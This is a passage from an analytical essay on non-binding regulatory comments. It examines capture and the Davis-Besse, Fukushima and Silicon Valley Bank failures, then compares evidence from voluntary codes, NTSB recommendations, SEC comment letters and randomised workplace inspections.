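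Parrillo agrees that firms often have no practical choice. In one of his examples, a bank examiner criticised a bank for a violation, citing an article the examiner had written in the Federal Reserve's magazine. The bank's advisers thought this improper, but the bank gave way because it did not want to fight its examiner.

The objection is stronger under this model, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the comment is right. A firm facing an even chance of an order would spend up to $60 million on a measure whether it was useless or vital. A comment may also be harder to resist than guidance in one respect, since it singles out one firm, which can't wait to see whether its competitors object.

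Parrillo replies, in a summary of the study, that officials seldom set out to coerce firms and that the pressure comes mostly from laws that require approvals, frequent inspections and heavy penalties. If officials were barred from issuing guidance that they knew firms would feel bound to follow, many and perhaps most agencies could issue none. This answers the charge of bad faith, but an examiner's good intentions do not make a bank freer to refuse. Parrillo accepts that removing the pressure would take much larger changes, such as fewer approval requirements.

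Parrillo's more practical remedy is what he calls principled flexibility. When an agency lets a firm depart from guidance, it gives its reasons in writing and lets other firms in the same position do the same. Competitors are then less likely to suspect favouritism, and the agency can make exceptions without abandoning its policy. But evaluating every request takes work and often needs a senior official's approval, so an agency with a small staff may find it easier to refuse. Parrillo recommends that agencies put most of this effort into the documents that firms feel most pressure to follow.

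The same idea suits comments. If the firm must give reasons for refusing, the regulator should have to explain in writing why those reasons are or are not good enough. A fair hearing before any order also helps. A regulator that expects to lose at the hearing is less likely to issue the order, so *q* is lower for a bad comment than for a good one. This protection weakens if the regulator can punish a refusal in another way, such as by delaying an unrelated approval.

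### Capture

Close dealings can also make a regulator too weak. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, makes this charge against the NRC. The title comes from an NRC chief who complained in 1987 that the agency had not needed to give in to industry pressure and had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. POGO also quotes an NRC spokesperson who said in 1984 that the category of generic safety issues was a deliberate accommodation to the industry. POGO is an advocacy group and chose its quotations to make a case, but both speakers worked for the agency, which makes their statements harder to dismiss.

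Regulators who depend on comments may be especially open to capture, because staff can give way without anyone noticing. An official who withdraws an order has to explain why, but one who softens a draft letter after a phone call may not have to. Firms will also learn which inspectors to trust, and the inspectors may come to share the firms' view of what is reasonable. Firms would then accept comments readily because the inspectors ask for little.

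Ayres and Braithwaite argue for friendly dealings because inspectors who behave like police officers learn less. Staff at mines and nursing homes gave useful tip-offs to inspectors who treated them well, and the inspectors could then use that information to be tough with the company. This seems right about how inspectors get information, but it doesn't show that a friendly inspector will use it against the company. Bank regulators face the same trade-off. Parrillo reports that they sometimes move examiners around to keep them from growing too close to a bank, but also value keeping people who know how it works.

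In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory on his own website, Braithwaite puts more weight on outsiders. He argues that without a third party in the process, business money will capture and corrupt regulation. In a coal mine, the third party might be the miners' trade union, which could ask why the inspector had dropped a recommendation about the roof. To do that, it would need to see the recommendation and the company's reply. Publication therefore guards against capture, but it may reduce the frankness that makes close dealings useful, and INPO keeps its rankings private. The SEC publishes the letters only once a review has ended. That is a reasonable compromise for company filings, but it would be a poor one for a safety hazard that took years to resolve, because the people at risk would not hear of it until the review ended.

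## Comments that failed: Davis-Besse, Fukushima and Silicon Valley Bank

At two nuclear plants and one bank, a regulator saw at least part of a serious danger and wrote to the firm about it, but did not use its binding powers in time. Only Davis-Besse avoided a disaster, partly through luck.

### Davis-Besse, 2001 to 2002

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor on Lake Erie in Ohio, which FirstEnergy ran at the time. A steel lid about six inches thick, called the vessel head, covers the reactor, and vertical tubes called nozzles pass through the lid. The cooling water contains boric acid, which can eat away carbon steel if it leaks and stays liquid. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC had known of this danger since at least 1979. In 1988 it asked plant owners for corrosion control programmes, and in 1997 it asked how they planned to inspect nozzles. After acid corroded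 several bolts on a valve at Davis-Besse, the NRC issued a violation in 1999 and FirstEnergy agreed to improve its programme. Inspectors judged the completed and planned improvements adequate, but never checked that the company had made the planned ones.

In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around the nozzles. A nozzle cracked this way could break off and leave a hole through which cooling water would escape. On 3 August the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01, which gave the owners of the most vulnerable reactors 30 days to say whether they would inspect their nozzles by 31 December. The inspection required a shutdown. An owner that did not plan to inspect by then could explain why its reactor would continue to meet the regulations until it did. The NRC had classed seven reactors as highly susceptible to cracking, and the owners of five of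 them sent plans to inspect by 31 December. The owner of D.C. Cook unit 2 asked to inspect in mid-January, and the NRC agreed because that reactor had already been shut for about a month in the autumn.

FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for 31 March 2002. Its reply to the bulletin (listed by the NRC under 4 September 2001) and its later letters made its past inspections sound more complete than they had been. Workers could see the head only through 18 openings, each five inches by seven. At the 2000 refuelling they had left some acid deposits in place because the restart schedule gave them no time to remove them. FirstEnergy had put off a modification that would have improved access for over a decade, mainly because of its cost. The NRC's resident inspector at the plant in 2000 had seen a picture of rust and acid on the head, but he did not recognise its importance,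 and the information did not reach colleagues who might have.

Even without that picture, NRC staff had good reason to suspect a leak. All six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. In mid-September the staff concluded that the plant met only one of the five safety principles they were applying. The plant's binding technical specifications allowed no leakage from this part of the reactor, but the staff believed they could not order a shutdown for breaking that requirement without proof of a leak, which they could get only during a shutdown. They instead drafted an order on the ground that a potentially hazardous condition might exist, and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November.

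At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February. Until then it would lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit and have an operator ready to start emergency cooling by hand. One NRC official regarded the measures as "window dressing". The NRC accepted within days, and only later learned that the operator would also have other duties. The NRC promised the company a written assessment in the near future and sent it a year later.

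The NRC put the added chance of damage to the reactor core during the seven extra weeks at about 1 in 200,000, ten times the level its own guidance suggested for relaxing technical specifications. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low because it left out corrosion. The NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once in its 28 years, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. FirstEnergy could therefore reasonably have expected the agency to prefer a compromise.

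The plant shut down on 16 February 2002. According to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the inspection focused on the nozzles, in line with the company's commitments under the bulletin. FirstEnergy removed about 900 pounds of boric acid, found three cracked nozzles and, in March, discovered a pineapple-sized hole in the head. Acid had eaten through the carbon steel to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was not designed to hold pressure and had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

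The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the agency had apparently come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant. The Commission rejected most of this. In his reply, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Chairman Meserve (2003) pointed out that the bulletin had allowed owners to justify a later date and that the staff had correctly predicted the size and type of the cracks. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the staff by corrosion they had not known about.

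Meserve's point about hindsight is fair for the seven-week delay, because the hole had probably taken years to form and an inspection in December would have found much the same damage. The point is weaker for the years before. In a 1994 memo, NRC staff had concluded that leaks through nozzle cracks could corrode the head, but that the damage would take at least six to nine years to matter. French plants had already begun stricter inspections. GAO could neither confirm nor refute the inspector general's finding about the cost of a shutdown, because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting at which it decided to allow the delay. Meserve accepted that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner.

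In April 2002 Ideastream Public Media (2002) broadcast a claim by David Lochbaum, a nuclear critic, that FirstEnergy had failed to report earlier signs of corrosion. In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest until then, for the damage and for inaccurate information. In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it agreed to pay $28 million. Juries later convicted a former manager and a former engineer over the false statements. Nobody penalised the company for declining to inspect by December, because the bulletin had left it free to decline.

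### Fukushima Daiichi, 2006 to 2011

Japanese ministries have long relied on administrative guidance, in which officials ask a firm to do something without legally ordering it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, compliance is voluntary, and officials may not treat a firm unfavourably for declining.

In September 2006 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body, revised its guidelines on how reactors should withstand earthquakes. They now also covered tsunamis that were very unlikely but reasonable to assume. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator, then asked operators to check their existing plants against the guidelines. This "backcheck" was administrative guidance, so an operator that finished late broke no law.

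Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, sent an interim report on one of them in March 2008. The final report was due in June 2009, but TEPCO missed that date. The commission that Japan's parliament set up to investigate the accident reported in 2012 that TEPCO had internally postponed the work to January 2016, and that NISA and TEPCO both knew the plant needed strengthening. NISA left the operator to act on its own initiative and tacitly accepted the delay. When the earthquake came, TEPCO had done none of the required strengthening on reactors 1 to 3.

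The backcheck produced a warning, but NISA did not receive it in time. In March 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level, and the company's previous estimate had been 5.7 metres. In July TEPCO's nuclear executives decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the calculation method before TEPCO built any defences. TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down.

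The parliamentary commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It said the company's greater expertise let it steer the agency that was supposed to control it. In one of its examples, from the early 1990s, the Nuclear Safety Commission was considering whether plants should prepare for long blackouts and asked the operators to supply the reasons why they need not.

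It is less clear than in the American cases whether NISA had a binding power to use. The minister responsible for NISA could order a plant to meet technical standards, but the government later argued in court that this power did not cover basic design. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held, with one judge dissenting, that the state was not liable. The majority reasoned that a sea wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. The ruling weakens the claim that a firmer regulator would have prevented the accident, though other defences, such as watertight rooms for the electrical equipment or generators on higher ground, might have kept some cooling going.

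Japan abolished NISA in 2012 and changed the law so that its successor could apply new standards to existing reactors.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 2019 to 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Most of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave quickly if they doubted the bank. It had put much of their money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. California's banking regulator closed it on 10 March 2023, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the case. Depositors had withdrawn more than $40 billion the day before.

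The Federal Reserve was the main federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank and its parent company. Its examiners send a bank written findings called matters requiring attention (MRAs) or, for more urgent problems, matters requiring immediate attention (MRIAs). The bank must respond with a plan to fix the problem. If it does not, the supervisor can lower the bank's rating, negotiate an informal agreement or issue a binding cease-and-desist order.

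When SVB failed, it had 31 open findings, 12 of which required immediate attention. The Federal Reserve lists the findings with their dates. They cover the following subjects.

| Subject | Open findings | Oldest dates from |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, data security and suppliers | 15 | June 2019 |
| Liquidity (having enough cash to pay depositors) | 6 | November 2021 |
| Lending and capital planning | 3 | August 2021 |
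| Board, internal audit and risk management | 3 | May 2022 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | June 2022 |
| Interest rate risk | 1 | November 2022 |
| Trust services | 1 | November 2022 |

The oldest finding had been open for three years and nine months, the liquidity findings for 16 months and the interest rate finding for less than four months. One of the liquidity findings concerned SVB's plan for improving its liquidity management, so the bank had responded but the examiners were not satisfied. The full review also found that SVB sometimes changed the assumptions in its risk models, which made the risks look smaller, instead of reducing the risks.

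Supervisors had several chances to go further. In 2021 they told SVB to expect an informal agreement, known as a memorandum of understanding, on its technology problems, but dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. In February 2021 the bank's parent passed $100 billion in assets, which moved it to a new supervisory team and stricter standards. The Federal Reserve had no plan for the change, and the new team did not take over fully until July. By autumn the team was considering a rating of "Deficient-1" for governance, but it held back because the previous team had rated the firm satisfactory only a few months earlier.

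On 31 May 2022 the supervisors issued SVB findings for immediate attention on its board, risk management and internal audit. On 17 August they rated the firm "Deficient-1". Federal Reserve policy presumes that an informal enforcement action will follow that rating, and staff began drafting a memorandum of understanding, which is an informal agreement. Four groups of officials at the Federal Reserve and the California regulator had to be involved, and some wanted to see whether upcoming examinations would add to the text. On 1 December the supervisory team warned senior officials that customers had moved out a net $49 billion so far that year and that the bank's securities had lost a good deal of their value. The memorandum was still in draft when the bank failed, nearly seven months after the rating.

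Staff told the reviewers that the culture of supervision had changed from 2018. Under the Vice Chair for Supervision, they felt pressure to reduce burdens on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion, although no formal policy required this. Resources were also short. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent, while the number of Federal Reserve supervision staff fell by 3 per cent. The Federal Reserve found it hard to judge how much the policy change had mattered, but thought it had played a part. In a covering letter to the review, the Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that its supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action".

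### The complaint about procedural findings

The Federal Reserve's critics drew a different lesson. In testimony the House Oversight Committee (2023) published that May, one witness said bank examination had come to resemble management consulting. He argued that tougher supervision alone would not help, because examiners needed to concentrate on the core financial risks that had brought SVB down.

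The list of open findings gives this argument some support. Nearly half concerned technology, data security and suppliers. Only seven dealt directly with liquidity or interest rates, and those were mostly about method. The 2021 examination looked at how SVB managed its liquidity, separately from how much cash and saleable assets it held. The interest rate finding was about simulation and modelling. Supervisors rated the bank's sensitivity to market risk as satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2022.

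But the May 2022 findings were about a weak board and poor risk management, which the Federal Reserve later named among the main causes of the failure. A critic could call those findings procedural too. Supervisors had also identified the liquidity problem well over a year before the run. Shorter lists might have helped supervisors see which findings mattered most, but supervisors would still have needed to act on them sooner.

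### The rules of 2025 and 2026

US regulators have since mostly followed the critics. In October 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed narrowing the use of MRAs. They issued the final rule in August 2026, effective 2 November. The Federal Reserve did not join them but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

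Under the rule published in the Federal Register (2026), examiners may issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking law, or for an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances or could reasonably be expected to do so under current or foreseeable conditions. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also counts. Examiners must base the finding on objective facts and sound reasoning, but need not quantify the risk. The threshold is lower for banks that are larger, more complex or otherwise riskier.

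Examiners can raise lesser concerns only as "supervisory observations". A bank does not have to respond to an observation, act on it, show it to its board or send a plan. Examiners may not track whether the bank made any changes, but they can use the underlying information when they rate it. One commenter suggested letting examiners turn an observation into an MRA if a bank repeatedly declined to act on it. The agencies refused to allow this unless the bank or its circumstances had changed enough to meet the MRA test.

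The FDIC is also ending two older kinds of finding. It will convert open findings of these kinds into MRAs where appropriate and close the rest, Consumer Finance Monitor reports. The OCC has published its internal manual on MRAs for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

MRAs still have an odd status. The agencies say that a bank must correct the problem, but also that failing to correct it is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice, the main ground for an enforcement order. The American Action Forum, a think tank that tracks the rule, calls MRAs nonbinding communications that often work as "de facto mandates". Parrillo's interviewees said something similar about guidance and bank examiners.

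The OCC and FDIC believe that the new test would have allowed supervisors to deal with SVB's risks early. They argue that a sharp rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022, so a bank's vulnerability to one could have justified an MRA. They also give poor contingency funding arrangements as an example of a risk to the insurance fund, and SVB had an open finding on this. They are probably right that the main financial findings would have met the test. It is less certain that the findings on the board and internal audit would have, because the agencies rejected some commenters' view that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble.

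The rule also does little to shorten the delay between a finding and an enforcement action. It sets no deadline for supervisors to escalate, and its requirement for objective facts could encourage the same evidence-gathering that slowed the Federal Reserve's staff in 2021. But an examiner with five findings to follow up may press harder on each than one with 31. The OCC expects the rule to save banks more than $100 million a year. It concedes that a narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks, though it thinks this unlikely. The rule is too recent for its effects to be known.

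### What went wrong with the comments and what with their use

None of the three firms refused outright. FirstEnergy agreed to inspect, but later than the NRC wanted. TEPCO took part in the backcheck, and SVB worked on plans to fix its problems. A duty to give reasons for refusing doesn't apply to a firm that agrees and then delays. This seems to be a weakness of comments themselves, because a firm that may lawfully decline a request can usually also choose when to fulfil it. If a binding rule had set a deadline, the regulator could at least have cited a breach.

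Regulators could fix much of this weakness by deciding in advance what happens if the date passes. The NRC set a date for the inspections but had no specific guidance on when to order a shutdown. GAO recommended that it write some, and the NRC replied that its existing guidance was sufficient. The Federal Reserve had a presumption that a poor rating would lead to enforcement, but no deadline for acting on that presumption. A regulator could state in the comment that an order will follow on a given day unless a senior official signs a public explanation of why not. The NRC could easily have explained its extension for D.C. Cook this way, because it had a specific reason for granting it. But staff may hesitate to send a comment if they know it could lead automatically to an order.

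False answers are harder to blame on the comments being non-binding. Davis-Besse was already subject to a binding ban on leaks, which also failed because the NRC relied on the company to describe the condition of the reactor head. Regulators often depend on the same kind of reports to enforce binding rules. But asking a firm to justify a delay does tempt it to mislead, since the people writing the justification want the delay. The NRC could have asked for the pictures from the 2000 refuelling instead of a description. TEPCO's case is different because it kept an estimate to itself for three years, and a general request to check the plant against the guidelines did not require it to hand over each calculation as it was made. A duty to report new hazard estimates within a few weeks would have given NISA the figure in 2008.

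Regulators also have reasons to hesitate before stopping a business, whichever instrument they use. An order to shut a reactor costs the owner a great deal of money and may turn out to be unnecessary, and the official who signs it has to defend it. Davis-Besse's binding leak limit did not make the NRC any readier to shut the plant. Milder orders help if they reduce the danger without stopping the business. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its governance, and a similar limit on SVB in 2021 might have slowed the growth that its controls could not keep up with. Davis-Besse had no obvious equivalent, because nobody could inspect the nozzles properly without shutting down the reactor.

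NISA deferred to a company that knew more than it did, while the American regulators deferred partly to their own earlier judgements. The NRC had rated FirstEnergy a good performer throughout the years when the hole was probably forming, so it sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions. The Federal Reserve's new team did not want to overturn a recent rating. Binding rules offer only limited protection against deference, because regulators who defer to an industry will also defer to it when they write its rules, as the history of Japan's blackout standard suggests. A reviewer who had no part in the earlier rating would have less reason to defend it.

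Outsiders could do little to correct any of this. Bank findings are confidential, so SVB's depositors and shareholders did not know about the 31 findings until the bank had failed. Publishing them would have put pressure on the bank, but it might also have started the run earlier. Nuclear regulators do not have that excuse for secrecy, since a reactor does not become more dangerous when people learn that its owner has put off an inspection.

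## Measured results compared with voluntary codes and binding rules

Davis-Besse, Fukushima and Silicon Valley Bank are famous because they went wrong, so they don't show how often regulator comments work. Researchers and agencies have gathered figures on a voluntary code in the chemical industry, on transport safety recommendations and SEC comment letters, and on workplace inspections that enforce binding rules. Some figures measure accidents or pollution, while others measure only how many recipients did what the regulator suggested.

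### Responsible Care and pollution

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the US chemical industry's main trade body, launched a voluntary code called Responsible Care in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and public opinion of the whole industry had fallen sharply. Every member of the association had to adopt the code's ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but the code set no limits on emissions. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment, but the association required no outside checks and, when King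 and Lenox wrote, had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that US plants must report, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Large plants and plants that make dirty products emit more even when well run, so King and Lenox predicted each plant's emissions from its size and product line and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Firms with higher emissions relative to the prediction were more likely to join the programme.

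Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was small, about 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes was about 0.4. When King and Lenox controlled for unobserved, lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That estimate relied only on the relatively few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox found only weak evidence that members did worse, but were more confident that the programme had not made its members improve faster.

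King and Lenox also found that after 1990 non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. They suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps because it drew outsiders' attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, comparing the two groups makes the programme look worse than it was.

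### Accidents and outside certification

The results for safety look better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers chemical plant accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members, but this is probably because companies with more dangerous plants were more likely to join.

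To separate the two effects, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a federal rule that required firms to cut hazardous air pollutants. Firms that emitted a lot of these pollutants had to clean up anyway, so joining Responsible Care cost them little extra. The economists argue that equipment for cleaning exhaust air has hardly any effect on accidents, so the rule should change accident rates only by changing which firms join. On this basis they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 per cent.

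That estimate is fragile because it is significant only at the 10 per cent level and implies that members without the programme would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. When the economists matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they estimated that it prevented only 0.66 accidents, which would still be a reduction of roughly 30 per cent. The smaller figure seems easier to believe, although matching can account only for differences that researchers can see.

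In a companion study, the same two economists found that members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. They explain the contrast by the different financial incentives for each improvement. Preventing accidents lowers a company's liability and insurance costs, and much of it depends on managers paying attention. Responsible Care encouraged that attention by requiring safety self-audits and having chief executives press their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment and often saves the company nothing. If they are right, a voluntary code can work when a firm already has reason to act and mainly needs prompting. A regulator's comment could presumably provide the same prompting, so the comparison with codes matters most for hazards that are expensive to fix.

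From 2005 the programme required members to get certified by an outside body. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared accidents at members' and non-members' plants before and after the requirement, and found no statistically significant effect on their likelihood or severity. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no statistically significant effect on emissions either.

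| Study | Sample | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Toxic emissions | Members improved no faster than non-members, and perhaps more slowly |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Serious accidents | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer a year per 100 member plants |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Accidents after certification | No significant change |
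| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Emissions after certification | No significant change |

Certification is the nearest thing in these studies to adding an outside reviewer to a voluntary code, and it made no measurable difference, though serious accidents are so rare that Li and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect. A certifier who checked only whether a company followed the code could presumably pass a plant that had all the right procedures but polluted as much as before. King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes combine impartial evaluation with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. Certification provided impartial evaluation, but not necessarily either form of outside pressure.

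### How often recipients accept NTSB recommendations

The NTSB has issued more than 15,700 recommendations since 1967 and closed over 13,000 of them. Although it cannot order anyone to act, recipients implemented 82 per cent of the closed recommendations, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

But the rate excludes open recommendations. The Board usually takes several years to close one, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, so a recommendation that a recipient keeps resisting may not lower the rate for a long time. Recipients also vary a great deal. In January 2026 the railway news site Trains.com reported that a journalism centre had found the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations (*Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations*). The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since the centre's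 figure covers only one agency and may include open recommendations.

In 2025 the Board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of about 90 per cent. In aviation it closed 17 as acceptable and eight as unacceptable, a rate of 68 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent for all other kinds of transport. Aviation recipients may have been more stubborn that year, or the Board may have asked them for more, but the rate alone can't show which.

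Some of the Board's successes are also modest. After a ship's anchor struck an oil pipeline off California in 2021, the Board recommended that the federal pipeline regulator publish a bulletin encouraging operators to adopt safety management systems. The regulator published it in March 2025, and the Board listed this among the year's significant achievements, though operators remained free to ignore the bulletin. The Board also asked a county emergency agency in Ohio to learn from the 2023 train derailment at East Palestine. The agency revised its plan to recommend that any list it obtains of a train's cargo go immediately to whoever is commanding the response. The Board considers its recommendation fully implemented, although the agency has no legal power to make fire crews or police follow the plan.

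The acceptance rate also misses some of the Board's influence. In 2025 the Board recorded 356 "safety actions", improvements that resulted from an investigation without a formal recommendation. After a light rail vehicle overran its stopping point at Norristown, Pennsylvania, in May 2025, the operator worked with investigators and cut the approach speed at end-of-line stations from 15 to 5 miles per hour. If companies often fix the simplest problems while investigators are still on site, the formal recommendations that follow will tend to address harder ones, and the acceptance rate will understate what the Board achieves.

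### What SEC comment letters change

SEC comment letters allow a better test, because researchers can see how companies' accounts and share trading change after a review. Johnston and Petacchi (2017), in *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting*, found that more than 17 per cent of the cases studied led immediately to an amended filing, often with revised financial statements or notes. That percentage isn't a success rate, because a company may have resolved the staff's concerns with an explanation alone.

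Johnston and Petacchi's findings on trading are more informative. Dealers buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, partly to protect themselves against traders who know more than they do. That part of the gap shrank after companies resolved the SEC's comments, which suggests that fewer traders had an advantage. Share prices also reacted more strongly to earnings announcements, which is consistent with investors finding the accounts more informative. Johnston and Petacchi checked whether companies had simply begun to volunteer more information and found no evidence of it, and they found little sign that investors took a letter as proof of poor reporting. However, the SEC chooses which filings to review, so companies that receive letters may differ from others in ways that also affect trading.

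Publishing a regulator's comments seems to make them considerably more effective. A study summarised on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance compared SEC reviews before and after the agency began publishing its comment letters. The study concluded that the letters had only a weak effect on companies' reporting while they were private and appeared to be effective once they were public. After the change, investors responded more strongly to earnings announcements made during reviews, particularly at companies with more independent directors or more committed institutional investors. The study found no conclusive evidence that SEC staff had become stricter, so the improvement probably came from outsiders being able to read the letters.

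This is some of the most direct evidence that a comment works better when others can see it. But the readers here were investors, who can sell their shares. The share price studies that Parrillo reviewed suggest that a published comment about a danger to a plant's neighbours would have a weaker effect.

Even within one agency, the results depend on who writes the letter. Do and Zhang (2017) found that individual SEC staff had distinct styles, with surprisingly large effects on the contents of letters, companies' remediation costs and the quality of their later reports. Women were generally tougher reviewers. If reviewers applying the same rules get such different results, a comparison between agencies may partly reflect the people each one employs.

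### Randomly assigned workplace inspections

Regulators usually inspect the workplaces that worry them most, so inspected firms often have more injuries than others. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some inspections at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces the agency had picked with 409 similar eligible workplaces it had not. According to a US Department of Labor review, the study measured how injuries changed over time in both groups. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the others, and injury costs fell by 26 per cent.

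Levine (2012) told a congressional committee in June that the researchers had found no effect of inspections on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. He also said that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. Brad Hammock, a lawyer who represented employers, was unimpressed that inspections reduced injuries, since that is the purpose of enforcement. He said in *The evidence is in*, an article for clinicians, that finding no effect on injuries would have been a bigger story.

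The same three researchers later studied a much larger federal programme, in which OSHA used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect from those with two to four times the average injury rate. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, reports that it covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work fell by 3 per cent over about four years at the chosen workplaces. OSHA inspected only about 80 per cent of those, and the researchers estimated that injuries fell by 4 per cent at the ones it did inspect, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so on these figures the agency spent about $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented.

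The federal effect is less than half the Californian one, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Part of the difference may come from the comparison group, because OSHA inspected 24 per cent of the workplaces that lost the lottery within three years of the draw. The researchers did not adjust the 4 per cent figure for this, so the true effect was probably somewhat larger. But the federal sample was more than ten times the size of California's, which is a reason not to expect a 9 per cent effect everywhere and to treat Levine's estimate in the billions with some caution.

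Both experiments measured the effect of an inspection, not of a binding rule, because the uninspected workplaces had to follow the same rules. Like a comment, an inspection can also point out hazards that the manager may not have noticed, and the experiments can't separate the effect of this from the fear of a fine. A visit followed by a non-binding letter might do nearly as well if most of the improvement came from the inspector's observations, but would do much less if it came from the fines.

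### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Recipients implemented 82 per cent of NTSB recommendations, companies amended 17 per cent of the filings in question, and inspections reduced injuries by 4 to 9 per cent. These figures can't be ranked against each other, because the first two count responses to comments and the third measures harm. A recommendation accepted by a single large airline may prevent many more accidents than one accepted by every recipient, which may prevent none.

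A board with a higher acceptance rate can prevent fewer injuries, as an invented example shows. One board makes ten recommendations, each of which would prevent one injury a year. Recipients accept nine (90 per cent) but had already planned the work for six of them, so the board prevents three injuries a year. A second board makes ten recommendations that would each prevent five injuries a year. Recipients accept only four (40 per cent), none of which they had planned, so the board prevents 20. An official whose superiors judge the agency by its acceptance rate has a reason to run it like the first board, and may do so unintentionally, since a recommendation that looks achievable is easier to defend in a meeting.

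Response rates are even less informative, because a hospital that tells a coroner it will do nothing, and explains why, has met its duty to respond. Under a comply-or-explain code, a company that wrongly claims full compliance gives no explanation, so a review of only the published explanations would miss it. A low response rate would still be informative, because a duty that recipients often ignore can hardly be working.

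The regulators also have different powers to fall back on. A company that wants to sell new securities has to satisfy the SEC's staff first, and OSHA can fine an employer. The NTSB has no such powers, but it often makes recommendations to agencies that do. When the Federal Aviation Administration responds to one by issuing a binding rule, the NTSB counts the recommendation as accepted. The NTSB's 82 per cent acceptance rate therefore partly measures how often comments lead to binding rules, rather than how well they work without them.

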